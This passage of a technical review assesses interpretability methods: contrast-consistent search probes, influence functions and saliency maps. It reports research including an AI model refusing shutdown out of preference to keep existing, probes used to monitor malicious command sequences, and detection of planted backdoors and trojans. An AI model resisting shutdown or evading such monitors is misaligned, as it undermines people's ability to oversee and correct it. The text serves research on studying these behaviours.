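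Bootstrapped prompting, the stand-in for the full method, did better on comments from news sites. When the task was to identify sexually explicit comments, the other methods tended to pick out toxic comments at least as much as explicit ones, while bootstrapped prompting mostly picked out the explicit ones. Working with labels and prompts therefore seems to reduce but not remove the weakness that Farquhar and colleagues found. The full method could give a different result, but Wen and colleagues report no test with a competing feature.

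### CCS in a benchmark for hallucinations

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) use CCS to detect hallucinations (false or unsupported statements in a model's answers), which it wasn't designed to do. Their benchmark of detection methods, *OpenHalDet*, covers 17 datasets, including question answering, summaries, code and software tool use. They list CCS as an imported method because its inventors tested it on questions with a fixed set of answers, not on text the model had written freely.

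The table shows AUROC in per cent, averaged over the datasets. Perplexity is a score based on how low a probability the model assigns to its own answer, and it requires no training.

| Model | CCS | Rank of CCS among 17 entries | Perplexity | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.4 | 17th | 73.2 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.7 | 17th | 66.4 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.3 | 12th | 64.8 | 75.7 |
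| Qwen3 14B | 60.4 | 13th | 68.6 | 75.7 |

The best entries all trained on labelled examples of hallucinations, so CCS could hardly have matched them. CCS also lost to perplexity on all four models, which is much worse because perplexity uses no labels either and is quicker to compute. CCS did have some good results, including fourth place with Llama 3.1 8B on questions about mathematical and scientific theorems.

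Li and colleagues used labels only to decide which end of CCS's scale meant "hallucination". They took activations from the last available layer by default instead of searching for a good one.

### How much a win over CCS proves

These studies chose the layer for CCS very differently. Canavan and colleagues picked the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary maths problems and used it for every probe, so if anything their set-up favoured CCS. Wen and colleagues searched all the layers and found that accuracy varied considerably between them. If a benchmark uses the last layer by default, a poor CCS result may therefore reflect the choice of layer as much as the method.

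The random starting point can matter even more. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained each CCS probe from 30 random starts on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. On Amazon reviews, every run had an accuracy of 94%. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%, so a single run could land anywhere in that range. The usual remedy is to train several probes and keep the one with the lowest loss, as Li and colleagues did with ten. This helps if some runs trained badly, but a low loss doesn't guarantee that a probe tracks truth.

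CCS also has a hidden requirement that "Yes" and "No" each be correct about half the time, as they were in the datasets used in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* explains that subtracting the average "Yes" activations is meant to remove only the effect of the word, but if most "Yes" texts are true, it also removes some of the information about truth.

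A little algebra shows how much. Say that true texts score t along the truth direction and false ones −t, and that "Yes" is correct for a share q of the questions. The "Yes" texts then average t(2q − 1), so after the subtraction a true one scores

$$t - t(2q - 1) = 2t(1 - q)$$

With balanced answers, this is still t. If 90% of the answers are "Yes", it is 0.2t, and a little noise can push the text to the wrong side. If all the answers are "Yes", it is zero. The variance between pairs along the truth direction makes truth prominent. This variance is proportional to q(1 − q), so it falls to 36% of its balanced value when q is 0.9 and to 4% when q is 0.99.

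In tests on real data, moderate class imbalance did little harm to CCS, but its performance dropped considerably once the split reached 20/80 on film reviews and 10/90 on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. A researcher can't check the balance without labels, so CCS isn't as free of supervision as it looks. The case that matters most for safety is also very unbalanced, because nearly all the actions a monitor checks should be harmless.

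Canavan and colleagues tested such a case using sequences of computer commands that were either safe or malicious. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained on labelled examples of an easy, unrelated task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

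Their maths results complicate the theory, though. CCS did much worse than with balanced data when every training solution was correct, as the algebra predicts, but about as well or better when every solution was wrong. Canavan and colleagues found this surprising and didn't explain it.

Finally, 50% is too low a floor. A random direction is as likely to score below 50% as above it, but a researcher who uses labels to choose which end means "true" can turn 45% into 55%. If random probes vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, flipping those that score below 50% raises the average to 54%. Picking the best of many layers raises it further. The Alpaca test set has 933 examples, so a useless probe's accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The better of two directions at the best of dozens of layers could easily reach CCS's 53% by luck.

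The same applies to the hallucination benchmark, where Li and colleagues also used the test set to fix the direction of the scores. Its smallest test set has 33 examples, on which random scores oriented this way would average about 58% or more. Canavan and colleagues include a random probe among their baselines, which deals with the problem, but neither of the other two comparisons reports one.

Beating CCS therefore shows only that researchers have got better at finding truth without labels since 2022. Internal coherence maximisation clearly shows this on ordinary benchmarks. But beating CCS is very little evidence that a new method is worth using, because perplexity beats CCS too. None of these three papers compares its probe only with CCS, which would be an easy baseline to beat.

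### Recasting CCS as an eigenvalue problem

To understand why CCS works when it does, Schouten and Bloem trained probes with each half of its loss separately. On Amazon reviews, the confidence term alone gave 94% accuracy and the consistency term alone 67%, compared with 93% for the two together. So the confidence term, which was supposed to prevent a trivial solution, contributes more than the consistency term that gave CCS its name.

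Schouten and Bloem argue that this happens because consistency is too easy to satisfy. If the activations barely vary along a direction, a probe using that direction gives both texts in every pair a probability close to 0.5, and the two add up to about 1. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions with a lot of variation, which often include the one that distinguishes the texts in each pair. They argue that a probe should instead look for consistency relative to the amount of variation.

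PCA on the differences, as shown earlier, maximises E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY], where X and Y are the scores of the "Yes" and "No" texts. One of Schouten and Bloem's two versions keeps only the last term, −2E[XY]. Along a truth direction, the two texts might always score 1 and −1 or the reverse, while along a noisy direction each text might score 2 or −2 independently. PCA gives the truth direction 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and the noisy one 4 + 4 − 0 = 8, so it selects the noisy direction. Keeping only the last term gives them 2 and 0, which selects the truth direction. The other version divides by the total variance instead.

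In both versions, the best direction is the solution to an eigenvalue problem, a standard calculation in linear algebra. A computer can solve it exactly, without a random starting point. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and for CCS it gives the lowest, median and highest of the 30 runs. The activations came either from the answer or from the full stop after it.

| Dataset and token | CCS | PCA | Difference version | Ratio version |
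|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, answer | 94 / 94 / 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| SNLI, answer | 49 / 86 / 90 | 77 | 82 | 73 |
| COPA (likely causes and effects), answer | 51 / 55 / 68 | 54 | 53 | 52 |
| Amazon reviews, full stop | 92 / 93 / 93 | 53 | 93 | 93 |
| Locations of cities, full stop | 98 / 98 / 99 | 51 | 99 | 99 |

The new versions match CCS where it is stable and fall within its range where it isn't. The results at the full stop also qualify the view that CCS's losses add nothing to contrast pairs. PCA did no better than chance there on three of the nine datasets, while CCS reached at least 92% on all three. PCA did find the right direction, but not in the component with the most variance.

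This is a repair to CCS as a way of finding truth. It has the same purpose and similar accuracy, and it removes one source of unreliability. It doesn't address the objection that another feature may satisfy the criterion better than truth does.

The eigenvalues are closer to a new use. The calculation returns a list of directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the texts in each pair contrast along it. If one eigenvalue is far larger than the rest, the pairs differ in one main respect, but if several are large, the dataset does not isolate a single feature. Amazon reviews had one dominant eigenvalue, while SNLI had a spread. In general, the eigenvalues were more spread out on the datasets where CCS was unreliable.

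On COPA, two eigenvalues stood out. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme scores along the top direction and found that it tracked whether an outcome was pleasant. For example, after a host served dinner, the outcome in which the guests went hungry scored 3.2 and the one in which they were gracious scored −2.3. The second direction picked the more plausible answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best CCS run.

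This is a sensible check on a dataset, but a simpler method might work just as well. In an appendix, Schouten and Bloem report that PCA's second component was right 71% of the time on COPA. Running CCS from several random starts and seeing whether the probes agree would also give a warning. The evidence comes from a single layer of one model.

The check counts features but doesn't identify them. Schouten and Bloem needed labels to learn that the second COPA direction was the useful one, and they had to read examples to learn what the first meant. If Alice's opinion were the only strong contrast in a dataset, the dataset would have one dominant eigenvalue, so it would pass the check.

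### Testing models for contradictory beliefs

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, use CCS to examine models instead of datasets. They pair a harmful statement with a safe one, often the same sentence with "not" inserted, and add "Yes" and "No" to each. A CCS probe scores all four texts. If the probe gives a high score to agreeing with both statements, or to disagreeing with both, they count this as a contradiction in what the model believes.

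Their measure of contradiction is the product of the two agreement scores plus the product of the two disagreement scores, where each disagreement score is 1 minus the corresponding agreement score. If the agreement scores are 0.92 for the safe statement and 0.14 for the harmful one, the measure is 0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86 ≈ 0.20. If they are 0.85 and 0.88, it is about 0.77.

They applied this to 16 models and included a control that replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Scores got worse for the models that had seemed consistent, so those models' probes were responding to the negation and not just to an extra word.

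This use still assumes that the probe reads the model's beliefs, which is the claim that the tests of CCS undermined. If the probe has found some other feature, such as how pleasant a sentence sounds, its scores could contradict each other even when the model's beliefs are consistent.

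## Influence functions: from predicting retraining to studying generalisation

Unlike Sadiekh and colleagues, who kept the original claim about CCS, defenders of influence functions kept the calculation but changed their account of what it measures.

An influence function scores each training example by its effect on a model's behaviour. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017) brought it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They wanted to trace a prediction back to the examples responsible for it, and they defined an example's responsibility as how the prediction would change if the model were retrained without it. Because retraining once per example is far too slow, they estimated this change with a formula.

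### Estimating the effect of a missing example

Let L(z) be the loss, or error, of the trained model on example z, and let n be the number of training examples. If someone removes z, the predicted change in the loss on a test example is

$$\Delta L(z_{\text{test}}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- ∇L(z) is a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss on z changes as each of the model's parameters changes slightly. During training, z pulls the parameters in the opposite direction, and removing z releases that pull.
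- H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse turns the released pull into a movement of the parameters. Koh and Liang compare it to the "resistance" of the other examples. If moving in some direction would greatly raise their loss, the parameters hardly move that way.
- ∇L(z_test) turns the movement into a change in the loss on the test example.

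A simple example is a model with one parameter, θ, that predicts θ for every input. Training it on 1, 2, 3 and 6 with the loss ½(z − θ)² gives θ = 3, the mean. Here H is 1 and the gradient for the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula predicts that removing the 6 changes θ by −3/4 = −0.75. The true change is −1, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The estimate is more accurate when each example has less effect on θ. With 100 examples averaging 3, the formula predicts a change of −0.03 for removing a 6, and the true change is −0.0303.

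The theory assumes that the loss surface is a bowl with a single lowest point, and that training has reached it. These assumptions hold for logistic regression, where Koh and Liang found that the predictions closely matched retraining. In one case study, they removed most of the children from a dataset of hospital patients, which made the model wrong about many other children. The formula identified the four children left in the dataset as the cause, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

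Another test used a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, where the assumptions fail, and still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes. However, it covered only the 100 examples with the highest estimated influence, and training continued from the finished parameters instead of restarting from scratch.

### Poor predictions for deep networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated this kind of check on larger networks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used the test image with the highest loss, and the correlation was 0.95 for the small network but 0.24 for the 50-layer ResNet-50. On ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15. The results also depended on weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. For a tiny network trained on measurements of iris flowers,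 the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it.

Part of the problem was that retraining is noisy. When Basu and colleagues trained the ImageNet model for two more passes without removing any images, the loss on one of their two test images changed by 0.68. They doubted that they could measure the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million against that much noise. So the low ImageNet correlations show that the formula didn't predict the outcome of retraining, but perhaps no method could have predicted it.

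### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae, Ng and colleagues, who hadn't worked on the 2017 paper, replied in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). They split the mismatch into five parts by starting from full retraining, adding the formula's approximations one at a time, and measuring how far the network's outputs moved at each step. The table gives these distances for a two-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models.

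| Source of the mismatch | Distance |
|---|---|
| Retraining starts from random parameters, while the formula starts from the trained ones | 57.9 |
| Researchers add a "damping" term so that they can invert the matrix | 30.8 |
| Training stopped before the loss reached its minimum | 61.7 |
| The formula treats the response as a straight line | 5.0 |
| The computer solves the equations only approximately | 3.3 |

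Bae and colleagues count only the last two as errors. They think the first three show that the formula estimates something other than the result of retraining. They named this quantity the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) and defined it as the parameters θ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(f(\theta, x_i),\, f(\theta_s, x_i)\big) \;-\; \epsilon\, L(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta_s \rVert^2$$

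Here θ_s is the parameters at the end of training and f is the network's predictions. The D term, a Bregman divergence, is zero when the new predictions equal the old ones and grows as they move apart. For the squared-error loss ½(z − θ)², D is half the squared difference between the new and old predictions. The middle term favours a higher loss on z, with ε = 1/n for removing one example. The last term keeps the parameters close to where they were. The PBRF therefore describes a model adjusted to fit one example less well while changing as little else as possible.

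The formula tracks this quantity much better than it tracks retraining. The table shows correlations between the estimated and actual changes in test loss for five networks trained on MNIST.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
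| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The match is weaker for ranking examples, which is what most users want to do. LeNet's rank correlation with the PBRF was only 0.52. The transformer had the largest leftover errors of any network in the study, though they were small compared with the other three parts.

### Whether anyone wanted to know this

Bae and colleagues designed the PBRF to match what influence functions compute in practice. Researchers were already adding damping and applying the formula to networks that hadn't finished training, and the PBRF's definition includes a term for each practice. With a linear approximation of the network and a quadratic approximation of the loss, minimising the PBRF objective gives exactly the influence estimate. A close match was therefore partly built into the definition. The experiments showed that these approximations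 introduce little error when a single example is removed.

There is a reason for this definition. Suppose that training in the toy example had stopped early, at θ = 2.5. Retraining to the end without the 6 gives 2, a change of −0.5. But training to the end with the 6 would have given 3, so removing the 6 accounts for −1 of the change, and training for longer accounts for the other +0.5. The formula, applied at 2.5, gives −0.875, which is closer to −1 than to −0.5. Bae and colleagues argue that in this respect influence functions may be more useful than the retraining they were meant to approximate.

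They test this directly in an appendix. They continued training twice, once with the example and once without, and took the difference. Across four datasets, this difference correlated with the influence estimates at between 0.52 and 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 when they used only the run without the example. This seems to me the best argument that the new quantity is worth knowing, because a developer might well ask what difference an example makes if training continues from the current point. The quantity is less useful for finding out whether a behaviour would have appeared at all without a particular document.

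Bae and colleagues also argue that many uses of influence functions don't need exact predictions of retraining. They gave random labels to 10% of their training digits, then ranked each digit by its estimated influence on its own loss. The top fifth contained over 80% of the wrong labels. But they compared this only with checking digits in random order. A better baseline is to check the examples with the highest loss first, which doesn't require a Hessian. Koh and Liang had beaten that baseline on spam emails, but with logistic regression, where the original theory works.

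Many researchers still want to know how a model would change if it were retrained without a given example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents the PBRF as a way to avoid unrealistic assumptions, but *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) still introduces influence functions as a substitute for this retraining.

### Texts that shape a large model's answers

Roger Grosse and Juhan Bae, two of the researchers behind the PBRF, then helped apply influence functions to much larger models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) covers four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The team looked for the training texts that made a given answer more likely, hoping to learn whether a model was repeating text it had seen or drawing on something more abstract.

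The Hessian of such a model is far too big to invert, so they used an approximation called EK-FAC. On an 810-million-parameter model, its estimates correlated with the PBRF about as well as those of a much slower standard method, and better than estimates that ignored curvature. The PBRF was clearly useful here because it gave them a target to judge algorithms against when retraining would have taken too much compute.

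In one example, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses because it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the most influential texts only shared words with the answer. One was about an Israeli coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential text was a scene in which Hal, a spaceship's computer, pleads with the crew to stay, and the second was about a man close to death in a desert.

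Grosse and colleagues reported several broader patterns:

- Influence was spread over many texts. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of texts accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the question, so typical answers didn't come from memorising a few passages.
- Larger models generalised more across languages. English texts had almost no influence on the Korean and Turkish versions of two questions in the smallest model, but a growing influence in larger ones.
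- Word order mattered a great deal. A text had a significant influence only if phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer.
- Role-play, such as objecting to shutdown, drew mainly on examples or descriptions of similar behaviour. The researchers took this as a sign of imitation rather than sophisticated planning.

These findings would be valuable for alignment if the scores reflect what happened in training. The researchers say they tested how well their estimates match the PBRF, not how well the PBRF captures the parts of training they care about. They expect the PBRF to miss large reorganisations inside a network, for example. They also didn't remove the Hal scene and retrain to see whether the model became more willing to shut down.

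The researchers also generally left texts out of their lists if the influence was concentrated in a handful of tokens, because these texts often looked irrelevant. They didn't know whether such texts were errors or real influences. The models they analysed were pretrained and smaller than the assistant that had given many of the answers.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had worse results with language models, reporting in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They blamed approximation errors, uncertain convergence and the definition of influence itself, because a model's parameters can change without its behaviour changing. That last objection also applies to the PBRF, which describes a small change in the parameters.

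### Averages over many training runs

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) return to predicting the effects of retraining, but with a better target. Training twice on the same data gives two different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. They therefore try to predict how removing data changes the whole distribution of outputs over many runs. A training example might make the results much more variable without changing their average. Grosse is also a co-author of this paper.

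In the distributional framework, influence functions can be derived as a limiting case of unrolled differentiation, which traces an example's effect through the steps of training. The derivation doesn't need a bowl-shaped loss. Unrolled differentiation is much closer to what Koh and Liang wanted to know than the PBRF is, and the framework deals with the noise that troubled Basu and colleagues. But a result about a limit doesn't guarantee accurate scores for a real model. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) extends the distributional approach to large language models with a calculation that avoids the Hessian.

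### Comparisons with keyword search

A search engine is the obvious low-compute baseline for finding training texts relevant to an answer. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), BM25 does better than gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and worse on others, and simple similarity measures have matched influence functions on text classification.

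A text can be relevant to a model's output without having changed the model, so Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used retraining to build a better test. They removed every sentence they could find with some property, such as a reflexive like "himself", and trained one model with those sentences and one without. They kept the test items that only the first model got right, since this suggests that the removed sentences had mattered. To isolate the property, they ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced a correct sentence ("The boy hurt himself") than an incorrect one ("The boy hurt herself"), then counted how many of the top ten came from the removed set.

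For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the influence functions' top ten had the property, more than BM25 found. For reflexives, influence functions reached only 30% while BM25 reached 100%, probably because searching for "himself" is nearly the same as searching for the property. On the other two grammatical patterns, BM25 matched the best influence method on one and did worse on the other. The version that ignored curvature was consistently the weakest, so the computationally demanding part of the formula does seem to help.

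Many of the "wrong" sentences were still related, such as "the boy hurt his knee". Facts were harder to judge. For a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. These rankings may still be right, because removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so the model may have learned many facts from scattered mentions. But some top-ranked sentences were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to the way they scaled the scores. They didn't remove the top-ranked sentences and retrain, which would have distinguished between these explanations. They also used small models and a single random seed.

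Embedding similarity is another option that takes little compute. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports a method that outperforms it, along with BM25 and a gradient-based method. The new method nudges the model towards and away from a sentence the model generated, then measures which training texts change most in loss. The result is evidence for looking inside the model, but not for influence functions in particular.

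### Uses in alignment research

Alignment researchers often want to know where a trait came from, and ordinary influence scores may be too imprecise for this. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, *Concept Influence* (2026) found that these scores tend to pick out texts that share generic concepts with the query rather than the trait itself. The Hal scene, for example, might score highly because it is about a computer in danger, whether or not it taught the model to object to shutdown. Measuring influence on a concept inside the model instead of on the loss was a more direct way to find the relevant texts.

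*Steering by Influence* (2026) uses the PBRF to weight examples when building a steering vector. It argues that the curvature term favours examples specific to the concept over ones that disturb the model broadly. This use doesn't depend on predicting retraining, and researchers can test it by checking whether the resulting vectors steer better.

Researchers who need the original counterfactual can now sometimes get it by another method. *Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of how advocacy on Wikipedia shapes models' values, uses TrackStar, a relative of influence functions, as a measure of relevance for a set of 72 documents, and MAGIC to estimate what would happen without a document. MAGIC works backwards through every step of a fine-tuning run, and the study repeats the analysis with five random seeds because a single run can be misleading. This is practical for 72 documents, but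 Sindlinger and colleagues did not test such methods, which scale poorly to large numbers of queries.

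## Saliency maps as debugging tools

A saliency map traces a prediction to parts of the input, rather than to training examples as an influence function does. For an image classifier, it is usually a heat map in which the brightest pixels are supposedly the ones that mattered most. Researchers were already promoting saliency maps for debugging before the best-known negative result, so debugging is a narrower use that survived rather than a new one. Unlike most of the uses discussed so far, it was tested directly early on, by researchers who planted flaws in models and checked whether the maps revealed them.

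### Maps that barely depend on the model

The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the score S for a class with respect to the input x:

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

A pixel gets a large value if a slight change to it would change the score a lot. Most other methods modify this idea, often to get cleaner pictures.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. A map that explains what a network learned should change a lot in both tests.

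| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how strongly the score responds to each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to make a coarse map | Passed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value | Mixed |
| Integrated gradients | Sums gradients between a blank image and the real one | Mixed |
| Guided BackProp | Sets negative gradients to zero while working back through the network | Failed |
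| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by Guided BackProp | Failed |

A toy example shows how a result can be mixed. Suppose a model computes S = 3x₁ + 2x₂ for an image with two pixels, x = (1, 4). The gradient is (3, 2), and gradient × input is (3, 8). Replacing the weights with random values, 1 and −3, changes the gradient to (1, −3) and gradient × input to (1, −12). The second pixel's sign has changed, but it still dominates the product because it is brighter. Similarly, a viewer can still make out the bird in a gradient × input map of a real image after the weights are randomized.

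Guided BackProp's maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no model. People may accept such a map because it outlines the object they expected the network to look at. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods failing their tests couldn't help with debugging.

Later work weakened that conclusion. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task, and that Guided BackProp passes when each image contains several objects and only one determines the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that pure noise does very well on the weight test because it is different every time. Guided BackProp also beat the gradient methods at identifying regions that change the prediction when covered. The sanity checks are therefore a poor way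 to rank methods, and they can't show whether a map helps anyone find a flaw.

### Four kinds of planted flaw

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested debugging itself. They planted four flaws:

- **Misleading backgrounds.** They put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting network was 97% accurate at telling the backgrounds apart with no animals in them. The maps correctly highlighted the backgrounds.
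- **Wrong labels.** They flipped 10% of the training labels. A mislabelled image's map looked much the same as when the network had trained on the correct label.
- **Lost weights.** They reset some of a network's weights, as a coding error might. Guided BackProp and several related methods barely responded to changes in the higher layers.
- **Unsuitable inputs.** They gave networks images unlike their training data. The maps could look similar to those from a suitable network, even though the ranking of the pixels was almost unrelated.

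The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw images, predictions and maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend each model on a scale from 1 to 5. With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on image backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Testers rejected models with other flaws more firmly, but mostly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. They might have relied more on the maps in a subject they knew less about.

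### When the user doesn't know what to look for

The background test used images that contained the misleading background, but someone debugging a real model may not know which images to inspect. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) therefore compared known and unknown flaws, using X-rays of hands and knees as well as photographs of dogs.

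The researchers added a signal to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. For example, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty might carry the tag. They counted a model as flawed if adding the signal to other images made it assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as sound if the figure was below 10% for every signal and class.

When the researchers knew about the tag and used images that contained it, the flawed models' maps usually highlighted it, but the maps of sound models that ignored the tag usually did too. The table shows how closely each map matched an ideal one that highlights only the tag, where 1 means identical.

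| Task | Gradient, flawed model | Gradient, sound model | Guided BackProp, flawed model | Guided BackProp, sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided BackProp was best at highlighting a tag that the model used, but it also tended to highlight one that the model didn't use, as one would expect from a method that behaves like an edge detector. For dog breeds, the gradient maps matched the ideal better when the model was sound. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

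To simulate an unknown flaw, the researchers compared flawed and sound models' maps of images without the added signal. They concluded that the maps wouldn't alert a user to the flaw. The scores alone are weak evidence for that conclusion. For the tag, three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is close to what the researchers call weak similarity. So the maps differed, but the measure doesn't account for how much two sound models' maps would differ anyway.

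The stronger evidence comes from a study in which 200 participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend deploying a dog-breed model. The researchers warned only some of them about possible misleading signals. The table gives median ratings.

| Shown to participants | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
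| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad, an averaged gradient map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV, which scores concepts the user names | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the flawed model, but the saliency maps lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, so they seem to have raised some doubt. With a warning, only the TCAV group rejected it, and TCAV works only if someone has already named the right concept. Influential training images, chosen with Koh and Liang's influence functions, led to the same lukewarm rating for every model.

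### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to the similarity measures. They showed that in their own toy task, even random maps scored 0.965 out of 1 for a known flaw. Instead, they trained a classifier to tell from a map whether the model behind it was flawed. For each planted signal, they built 100 flawed and 100 sound models and kept 30 of each for testing. On simple shapes, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the signal was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise, compared with 50% for guessing.

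So the maps contain information about flaws, though often in a form that people can't see. But the classifier was trained on maps from models with the same flaw, and someone has to know about a flaw to build that training set, so this doesn't make the maps a tool for finding unknown flaws.

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, used a better comparison. They measured how far a network's maps differed from those of 12 ordinary networks, relative to how much the 12 differed from each other, and tried this on 24 deliberately abnormal networks. The four saliency methods flagged almost all the networks in the groups where ordinary accuracy had usually fallen, but a standard test would often reveal that drop anyway. The methods missed every network trained without one class of images or with blurred faces.

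The results for hidden cues were more varied. Integrated gradients flagged all four networks trained with class numbers printed on some images, even though the test images had no numbers. But it flagged only one of six networks with a backdoor, a planted pattern that makes a network misbehave. When given images that contained the pattern, all four methods picked them out very well, with AUROCs of at least 0.94. Saliency maps can reveal some flaws on ordinary images, but they are much more dependable when the user has an example of the problem.

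Looking at training images may avoid this limitation. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a patch added to the training images, and often classified sheep without the patch as cows. Ordinary maps of those test images couldn't reveal the patch because the images didn't contain it, but heat maps of influential training images did.

### The trojan-finding benchmark

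In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) turned this kind of test into a benchmark. They planted 12 trojans, triggers that cause a particular wrong answer, in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Four triggers were small pasted patches, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as wood grain, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that made it answer "cicada".

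They first gave 16 saliency methods an easy version of the task, using images that already contained a patch. They measured how well each map matched the patch's location and compared the results with those of an edge detector. Across two networks, only occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn and records how the prediction changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods did modestly better than it on average. Denain and Steinhardt read these results more favourably, noting that most methods found the patch's approximate location. But an edge detector doesn't examine the model at all, so a method that does should be able to beat it.

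Even a perfect map would have limited value here, because someone who already has a photograph with a smiley face on it can see that the network labels it a bullfrog. Casper and colleagues also tested nine methods that don't need an example of the trigger and instead generate images likely to produce a given answer. They showed the results to 1,000 people, who had to choose the real trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method got people above 50% on average, and none worked when the trigger was a visual style.

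These tests are hard in some ways, but they are easy in that networks learn trojans unusually strongly and the multiple-choice format gives users a list of candidates they wouldn't normally have. Twelve trojans also can't represent every kind of flaw, so failing these tests doesn't prove that a tool is worthless.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that a later competition based on the benchmark set a new record, though helping people find trojans reliably was still difficult. One entrant identified all four of the competition's secret trojans using *TextCAVs* (2024), which ranks concepts described in words by their importance to a class. This result is encouraging for verbal methods but isn't evidence for heat maps.

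### Tasks where the maps helped

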